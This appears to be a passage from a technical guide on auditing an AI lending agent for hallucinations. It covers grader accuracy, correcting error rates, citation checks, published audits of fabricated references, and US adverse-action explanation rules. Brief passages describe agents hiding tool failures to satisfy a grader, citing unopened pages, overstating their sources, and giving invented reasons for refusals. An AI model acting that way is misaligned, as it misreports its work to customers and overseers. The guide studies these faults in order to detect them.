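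These models date from 2025, and the test was unusually hard for them because Liu, Yang and colleagues kept only runs on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not fully agreed. Human annotators also had trouble identifying the responsible step. They initially agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%.

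*AgentHallu* counts a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong, so the car-loan case would not count, though Trajel's reviewers could have marked it. An auditor who wants to know how many customers received false information can use the *AgentHallu* rule, but one who wants to prevent the next error should also examine the steps. A short program can do some of this checking without a model, by flagging every run in which a tool returned nothing or an error but the reply still states a result.

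### How accurate model graders are

Badave and colleagues' reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per run. At that pace, checking 10,000 conversations would take one person about a working year. A lender with that much traffic will want a language model to do most of the grading, and will need people to label a smaller set to measure how often the model's grades are wrong.

The grader's instructions can matter more than its general ability. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers to general questions, then gave the answers to seven model graders. The human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim. The researchers compared two main prompts. A "reference" prompt asked, in effect, whether the reference answer supported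 everything in the model's answer. An "accuracy" prompt told graders that missing from the reference is different from false. These are the results for the two most capable graders:

| Grader and prompt | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reference prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, accuracy prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference prompt | 84 | 43 |
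| Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy prompt | 54 | 58 |

With the reference prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 was much less strict. Many false alarms came from true details that the short reference answers omitted. In a separate test, cutting such details from the answers lowered the false-alarm rate under the reference prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. A longer version of the accuracy prompt did not consistently improve the results. With the standard accuracy prompt, the two graders' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.78, depending on which model had written the answers. Two people reached 0.81 with each other on a subset of 300.

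An audit that counts unsupported claims as errors, as the lender's does, has to give the grader the full documents and tool results. If the grader has only a one-line reference answer, any true detail missing from that answer will look invented.

A grader without the source has to judge a claim by whether it sounds right. It could not know whether the lender charges £80 or £150, and both sound plausible. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers also had it label longer answers using only its own knowledge, with no reference answer or search, but they caution that the 95.3% does not establish its accuracy on those.

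Invented details are also easy to miss when they are attached to something real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on code requests, some of them impossible to fulfil, and checked its grader against 138 human-labelled responses. The grader caught 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of the responses it flagged were hallucinations. Most disagreements between the grader and the human labels involved a real software package with an invented function. The lender's equivalent is a citation to an invented section 7.4 of a real policy document, and confirming the error requires looking up the cited section.

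Graders can also flag accurate reports as hallucinations. The Trajel judge sometimes marked a tool failure as a factual hallucination when the agent had only reported the failure. Tuning an agent to satisfy such a grader could teach it to hide failures.

Other errors are visible only across several messages. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality gate failed none of the conversations. Typical defects included items in the cart that the customer had not ordered and the agent applying "confirm my order" to the wrong proposal.

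The zero is weak evidence of what the judge could detect, however. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about carts or order confirmations under brand voice. The scores also had no effect on the gate, because the company had set it to fail only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An auditor should read a grader's raw notes and trace what happens to them before blaming the grader for missed errors.

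The human labels need checking as well. OpenAI had people assess claims extracted by its GPT-5 grader, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which made it more confident in the grader. This is a good reason to distrust the human labels, but the grader's accuracy remains uncertain. OpenAI reported an error rate of 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking, and unless the sample had an unusually high error rate, the 25% disagreement rate is far larger than the rate being measured.

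*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found similar problems in the published labels of two datasets. Human adjudicators sided with Gemini in about three quarters of the cases where it alone disagreed with a label. When GPT alone disagreed, they sided with it in 8% of cases in one dataset and 30% in the other.

Reviewing only the conversations where the grader and the label disagree tends to raise the grader's apparent accuracy, because nobody rechecks the cases where both are wrong. The lender should have two people label each conversation without seeing the grader's verdict, resolve their disagreements, and then recheck some of the conversations where both people and the grader agreed.

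### Correcting the rate for grader errors

Suppose the grader flags 434 of 10,000 conversations, a raw rate of 4.34%. On conversations that people have also labelled, it catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones (all of these figures are invented). The flagged share p combines true and false flags. If θ is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

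p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0434 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 3.0%

Of 10,000 conversations, 300 contain a hallucination, and the grader flags 240 of them. It also flags 194 of the 9,700 clean conversations, so 45% of its flags are wrong even though its false-alarm rate is 2%.

Statisticians call this formula the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, together with a confidence interval. The interval is essential, because small changes in the grader's error rates can move the result a long way. With 434 flags in each case, the corrected rate would be:

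| True cases caught | Clean conversations flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.7% |

The false-alarm rate matters most because nearly all conversations are clean. If the lender's 2% comes from 4 wrong flags among 200 clean conversations, its 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.5%. If the same 2% comes from 40 wrong flags among 2,000, the corrected rate lies between about 2.1% and 3.7%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity and the flagged share.

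When true errors are rarer, even a large calibration set may not be enough. At a true error rate of 0.3%, the grader would flag about 223 conversations, only 24 of them correctly. With no true errors, it would flag about 200, give or take 27 by chance. The lender could not reliably tell these two cases apart, even if it knew the false-alarm rate exactly.

The formula can also give a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether models recommended titles that existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three labelled titles. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

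*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often peer reviews overlap, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below the false-alarm rate. To calculate intervals, the researchers randomly redrew both the papers and the grader's error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time. The lender can calculate intervals the same way by redrawing conversations instead of papers, but it should not present a rate set to zero as evidence that the agent makes no errors. The formula also cannot correct for a grader that flags nothing, as Zhang, Wang and Lei point out about their own quality gate.

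For rare errors, people can instead check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations, and the lender can weight each sample's hallucination rate by the size of its group, as in stratified sampling. In the example, they would expect to find hallucinations in about 55.3% of flagged conversations and 0.63% of unflagged ones, which again gives 434 × 0.553 + 9,566 × 0.0063 ≈ 300. A sample of 600 unflagged conversations would contain only about four of the missed cases, so the estimate would still be rough, but it would not rely on error rates measured on older conversations.

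Those rates may not carry over from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one calibration set can serve several models only if the grader behaves the same way on all of them. Valjakka and colleagues' results suggest that it often will not. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 9% of the correct answers from Gemma-2-9B but 27% of those from Mistral-7B. The lender should label a fresh sample whenever it changes the agent's model, the grader or the grader's prompt.

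The calibration also has to use the same unit as the published rate, whether that is claims or answers. If a grader has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in about 13% of fully correct seven-claim answers.

A corrected rate can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. In the recommender audit, the grader made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. If the lender wants to contact customers who received false information, people will have to read all 434 flagged conversations to find the 240 real cases. They will still miss the 60 cases among the 9,566 conversations that the grader passed.

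## Checking whether citations are real and support the claim

When an agent cites a source for a claim, the auditor has to check the citation as well as the claim. The source may not exist, the citation may get its details wrong, or the source may be real but not support the claim. Four checks cover these possibilities, and it makes sense to start with the quickest, because looking up a source takes seconds and reading it takes minutes.

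### Four checks and their metrics

Suppose the lender's agent made 500 claims that needed a source and attached one citation to each of 400 of them (these figures are invented):

| Check | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Existing sources, as a share of all citations | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Are its details right? | Citations with every required detail right, as a share of existing sources | 372 of 392 (95%) |
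| Did the agent open it? | Sources the agent fetched before answering, as a share of existing sources | 353 of 392 (90%) |
| Does the cited passage support the claim? | *Citation precision*: supporting citations, as a share of all citations | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| | *Citation coverage*: claims with a supporting citation, as a share of claims that need one | 320 of 500 (64%) |

The auditor has to decide what counts as the source for the first check. For the lender, it includes both the document and the cited section, so the invented section 7.4 fails. The details required for the second check might be the document's title, version and date. For a court case, they would be the parties, court, year and page.

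The third check, whether the agent opened the pages it cites, needs the agent's log. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, requires a list of every page an agent visited and, where a task asks for sources, checks that the cited pages are on the list. A page does not count as opened if the agent saw only its title and a few lines in the search results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A citation to an unopened page can still be right, since the lines in the search results may contain the fact, so this check is better for finding citations that deserve a closer look than for measuring an error rate.

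A report has to give both precision and coverage because an agent can raise one by lowering the other. If the lender's agent kept only its 200 safest citations and 196 of them supported their claims, precision would rise from 80% to 98% while coverage fell from 64% to 39%. Many researchers call coverage *citation recall*, as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does, so a reader has to check whether a published "citation accuracy" figure measures precision or coverage.

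Some claims need two sources together, as the £80 fee needs both the fee schedule and the account balance. For coverage, such a claim should count as supported if the pair supports it. For precision, a source counts as supporting if the claim would be unsupported without it.

### Matching a citation to a record

A failed lookup can mean that the agent invented the source, or that the checker searched badly or in the wrong place. How often a search misses a real source depends on the kind of record.

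For books and papers, a checker usually looks up the identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article), and searches for the title separately, because a real DOI can belong to a different paper. According to *MuninAI* (2026), an earlier study of references in 931 papers found that the DOI field consistently had more errors than any other. Title searches have to tolerate typing errors, shortened titles and changed punctuation. They also fail on translated titles. If a citation gives an English version of a German title and the index holds only the German one, the checker has to search for the original title, or for the author and year.

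The volume and page in a legal citation should lead to the named case, so a checker can test whether they match. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the volume and page lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* instead. A checker that looked up only the number would pass the citation. Checkers also often flag correct citations as fake. The paper's test material included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while one running on GPT-5 tried other sources and flagged 25.0%.

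*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that a small index can greatly inflate a reported hallucination rate. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statute articles they cited in an index built from court decisions. This check classed 15–21% of the citations as hallucinated. Ten weeks later he looked up the same citations in a much larger index from the same registry, and the rate was 0.1–1.1%. All 54 citations that the small index had flagged were real. The large index flagged four citations. Two gave article numbers beyond the last article of their code, one was real but no court had cited it, and he could not classify the fourth, which the legislature may have repealed. The ranking of the four models also changed, but the differences between them were not statistically reliable with either index.

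An auditor can measure this problem in advance by looking up a few hundred citations known to be real. If the index finds only 95% of them, an agent that invents nothing will still appear to invent 5% of its citations. The lender is in a better position than most because it owns the documents its agent cites and can build a complete index. The index has to include old versions, or a citation to a section the lender renumbered last year will look invented.

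The main difficulty in checking web citations is telling a dead link from an invented one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each link that failed to load in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none. They describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their software. But 99.7% of the blocked pages they later checked with a real browser were live, so excluding them could not have hidden many invented links. The rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that no longer loads would count as hallucinated if it was never saved.

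Blocked pages cause more trouble in the fourth check, because nobody can judge support without reading the source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) retrieved only 58.3% of 396,670 cited pages. Forums and question-and-answer sites made up 16.6% of all the sources but only 8.6% of those it could read, so any rate calculated from the readable pages describes a different mix of sources from the full set. *LongSearchEval* (2026) sensibly records timeouts, blocking and temporary outages as access failures, separate from invented links and from readable pages that do not support the claim. The lender should likewise have a "could not check" verdict and publish the share of citations that receive it.

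### How accurate citation checkers are

Several groups have built software that runs some of these checks automatically. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that extracts each reference from a paper, searches the web and scholarly databases, and compares the title, authors, venue and identifier with what it finds. Tested on 2,889 correct and 467 bad references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of the bad references and wrongly flagged 149 of the correct ones, an accuracy of 94.9%. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested legal checkers on excerpts from court briefs, half of which they had altered to contain an error, together with case summaries written by language models.

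| Checker | Material | Bad citations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Academic references | 95.1% | 74.9% |
| GPTZero | Academic references | 72.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 with legal search tools | Legal texts | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Legal texts | 62.8% | 76.1% |

The last column depends on how common bad citations are, as with any grader. Bad citations made up 14% of the academic test. If they made up 1%, only about one in six CiteAudit flags would be correct, so a person would still have to review the flags.

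A checker that raises no false alarms on clean test data can raise many on real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues also built a test set with fakes made by altering official records. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in that set, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts. References in real manuscripts are messier, which probably explains much of the difference. A lender choosing a checker should test it on citations from the lender's own agent.

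CiteAudit labels each reference real or fake, and a wrong author or venue is enough to make it fake, so the first two checks are merged. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses three classes and labels each field separately. Its test set includes 807 citations from 647 papers that the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference rejected for fabricated references. Separate field labels are more useful to the lender because an invented document and a wrong date on a real one need different corrections.

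The legal results also vary by type of error. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Many free copies of court opinions have no page numbers, so a better model alone would not solve this.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

In May 2026, two research groups published very different counts of invented references in scientific papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the first as a *Lancet* letter, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces at length. The team collected 2.47 million biomedical papers, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PMID, the reference's record number in the PubMed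 database.

For each reference, software fetched the record with the cited identifier and compared it with the citation. It filtered out formatting problems, partly with a language model, and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the title, and as a reference error with a wrong identifier if at least one did.

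This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and estimated the method's precision at 91%, but the team did not measure how many fabrications the method missed.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They searched for every title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they looked these up in Google Scholar.

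Some references had failed to match long before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues took the unmatched share before late 2022 as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Their data ended that month. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

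The preprint archives account for only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. The *Lancet* team also found a much lower rate, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

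The restriction to references with a PMID is probably the largest cause. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed record, so an invented reference will have a PMID only if someone attached another paper's number. Most other invented references would fall into the 23% of references that the *Lancet* team left out. The team describes this group as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material, which is compatible with this explanation, because even if all of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% were in the group, they would make up only about 1.2% of it.

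The two methods also treat doubtful cases differently. The *Lancet* team confirmed each fabrication separately and dropped anything that looked like a garbled version of a real title. Zhao and colleagues measured an excess over a baseline, which includes whatever else made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of very recent work. They found higher rates in papers whose wording suggests AI use, which supports their reading. Their estimate is probably closer to the true total, but the *Lancet* count is the better source of individual cases. Neither method establishes who or what invented a given reference. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* team also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

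Both audits cover references that authors had already chosen, edited and sometimes checked, and they mix AI-written references with ones that people found themselves, so neither figure is the error rate of an AI agent. An excess of 0.27% could arise if AI tools supplied 1% of references and invented 27% of those, or if they supplied 10% and invented 2.7%. Checks after submission seem to remove few non-existent citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints survive into the journal version. How many the authors removed before submission is unknown.

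To learn an agent's own rate, an auditor has to collect its answers before anyone edits them. The wording of the request also affects whether an agent cites sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten deployed models and found that, in 3,030 responses, no model gave formal citations unless asked. The lender should therefore test its agent with its real instructions, including any that require a link for every fee.

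### Tests of search, research and legal agents

Rao and colleagues tested links from eight search-equipped models and two *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were hallucinated by their definition, and 5.4% to 18.5% failed to load, whatever the reason. The combined hallucination rate was 10.7% for the agents and 4.8% for the search models, but nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had the highest rate of any system (13.3%). OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search models.

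The share of dead links that are stale, meaning they once worked, helps to identify the cause. About 65% of the OpenAI research agent's dead links had once been real pages, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link, so they may have written the addresses from memory. These models are old, but the diagnosis works for newer ones. When Rao and colleagues gave three later models a tool for testing links before answering, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%, although the tool could not classify 10–20% of links.

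Removing invented links does little for the fourth check, whether the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents and scored each citation on whether the link worked, the page was relevant and the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claim. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 47.7% of its citations supported the claim.

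As Onweller and colleagues let agents search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance hardly changed. Their scoring is strict. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge fails any unclear case. Agents can therefore lose points for sentences the citation was not meant to cover, so the true levels of support may be higher, and longer passages could explain some of the fall.

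Such low support has more than one cause. The source may be irrelevant. In a small test in *BizSage* (2026), a research agent called InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The agent may also cite the wrong source from among several good ones. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced errors through systems in which several agents share the work. In the two systems that used stronger models, most errors arose when the lead agent attached citations, rather than from hallucinations in the agents below it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found something similar in conversations donated by users of four chatbots. Some claims rested on pages that the chatbot had found but did not cite, which lowers coverage even though the chatbot had the evidence.

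A citation can also support only part of a claim. If the lender's agent writes that early repayment is free and links to a schedule under which it is free only after month 24, a hurried grader may pass the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a related fault, *smoothing*, in which a report draws a stronger conclusion than its sources allow. They had one agent collect evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents and another look for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5.

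Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or worse, which the researchers consider materially misleading, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well as Sol even though it opened few of its sources. Singha Roy and colleagues think that reading more of the documents would reduce smoothing. That may be true for a given model, but the share of its sources that a system opens does not predict which system exaggerates least.

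Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include nonexistent cases and names that do not match the reference. Real cases that do not support the argument are excluded and need a separate count.

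*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries. That study counted both false statements and answers that misapplied real sources, yet Ovcharov describes the range as a rate of fabricated citations. The range is not comparable with the 6.57%, because the studies counted different errors and the range is a share of queries, while the 6.57% is a share of citations. AI hallucinations still come up in court. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public count of 2,203 such cases, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026.

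### Partly correct references in the KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and judged that only five accurately pointed to a real source. GPTZero sells a citation checker and promotes it in the article, so it has an interest in finding many faulty citations. But it published its verdict on each one, which lets readers reclassify them.

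GPTZero labelled 16 citations as hallucinations and 12 as "unsure", and said it could not determine whether the other 12 had a source. All 28 in the first two groups seem to correspond to a real page, but with a wrong title, author or date. For example, one cites "Zelora: Home Electrification Made Accessible with Smart Technology", but the closest match is an announcement headed "Intellihub and Bunnings Launch Zelora". Under the four checks, these citations pass the check for existence but fail the one for details, and many would be reference errors by the *Lancet* team's rule.

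The 12 undetermined citations belong in neither group. One is to a "Digital Services Overview" from an Austrian bank, and GPTZero's best match is a page with a German title. The cited title could be a loose translation of the German one or an invention.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two tables gives:

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly | Does not | Not assessed |
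|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Unable to determine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

GPTZero accepted five references, three of them despite a wrong author or year. Only one of the five fully supported KPMG's claim, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones. An audit that used only the verdicts in the first column would have rejected those six and accepted an article about the bank UBS that, according to GPTZero, does not describe the AI agents KPMG wrote about.

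The unsupported claims are the more serious finding, and GPTZero is not the only source for them. KPMG cited a 2019 press release to show that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release does not mention AI. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. Still, it was the count of references that spread. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, repeats that only 5 of the 45 citations were accurate and does not separate wrong titles from missing sources.

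## Checking explanations, disclosures and reports of the agent's own work

The auditor can check a citation by opening its source. When the lender's agent explains why the lender refused a loan, or reports that it has checked an account, there is usually no such source, so the auditor checks the claim against the lender's own records of the decision and of the agent's actions.

Suppose the lender also offers loans in the United States, and its agent tells a refused applicant, "We declined your application because your income is too low" (the lender's cases in this section are all invented). The applicant's income is low, and the lender's policy lists low income as a ground for refusal. But the decision log shows that the lender refused the application because of a recent bankruptcy and would have accepted the income. The explanation's only false claim is that low income caused the refusal,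 but it is still a fabrication because the agent invented that reason. A grader who only checks the income against the application and the rule against the policy will pass the explanation. To catch the error, the grader has to check that the stated reason led to the decision.

### What US law requires when a lender refuses credit

An *adverse action notice* is the message in which a US lender tells someone that it has refused them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it, and a set of rules called Regulation B gives the details. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must be in writing and contain

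- a statement of the action taken;
- the lender's name and address;
- a statement of section 701(a) of the Act, which bans discrimination in lending;
- the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance;
- either the specific reasons for the refusal, or a statement that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and will then receive them within 30 days.

The lender has 30 days to send the notice, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The reasons have to be specific and the principal ones. A bankers' forum thread, *reg b adverse action*, quotes the part of Regulation B that rejects vague reasons, such as failing to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

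The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, publishes an official commentary on them. It requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). A lender that uses a scoring system cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the principal reasons. Copying the "key factors" that lowered someone's credit score is not enough, according to a passage of the commentary that the CFPB quoted in a circular.

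In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. An April 2026 amendment to Regulation B left the notice requirements in place.

An agent can refuse credit without sending anything that looks like a notice. For example, if a lender tells a consumer it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record, the CFPB treats this as denying an application, and the notice rules apply. The lender's agent could do the same in an ordinary chat, so the auditor should search conversations for informal refusals as well as check the formal notices. Keyword searches will miss some refusals, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets a lender describe them in any words.

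### When measures of faithfulness disagree

An agent's explanation of a lending decision can be wrong because the agent misstates the reasons that the lender's decision system recorded, or because the recorded reasons are wrong. An auditor can find the first error by comparing the explanation with the record. The second is harder to check if a machine-learning model makes the decision, because the model produces a score and separate software has to work out which factors mattered most. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaved for that input.

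There are many measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that they can contradict one another. In the following three, s is the model's score, and "removing" a factor means replacing it with a neutral value:

- *Infidelity* applies to explanations that give every factor a weight. It is the average of (predicted change in s − actual change in s)² when factors change, so lower is better.
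- *Sufficiency* is s(all factors) − s(only the named factors). Lower is better, because it means that the named factors produce most of the score by themselves.
- *Comprehensiveness* is s(all factors) − s(all except the named factors). Higher is better, because it means that the score depends on the named factors.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four factors and a score of 20. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, each of which names the two factors with the largest weights:

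| Weights for factors 1 to 4 | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation has zero infidelity because its weights match the four drops exactly, but factors 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. The example proves that such conflicts can occur but doesn't show how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify exactly what it claims about the model, and that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose.

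They apply this to a method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. Each factor's share, called its *Shapley value*, is its average effect on the score over every order in which the factors could change from one applicant's values to the other's. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

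Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits those 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons will name late payments and inquiries. Correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit file had that figure wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

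Measuring the effect of each factor alone would fix this case but fail in others. If either of two factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, changing only one has no effect, so neither appears to matter. The auditor should therefore write down what counts as a principal reason before calculating anything. The auditor also has to choose an approved applicant for comparison. Shanklin and colleagues favour one who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger applicant.

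### A true reason can still be bad advice

If a decision follows fixed rules, an auditor can work out exactly what caused it, but an explanation that gives a true cause may still be useless to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing that has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules the family out. Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, attributed the refusal to the family's assets and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

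Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while leaving the person's request unchanged. When each of several reasons is enough for a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

To test this, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules on software access and US benefits into programs that give exact decisions, and scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In six of the seven rule sets, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not describe real applicants.

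Checking whether the stated reason was true did not help identify useful explanations. Arunkumar V measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a check scores a random good explanation above a random bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For refusals with several reasons, the check for a true reason scored 0.49. Three language models asked to judge whether the reasons were true did only slightly better (0.56 to 0.62), and they gave 84–89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. Asking whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved worked better. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on that question, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67, so an auditor should test a judge on cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

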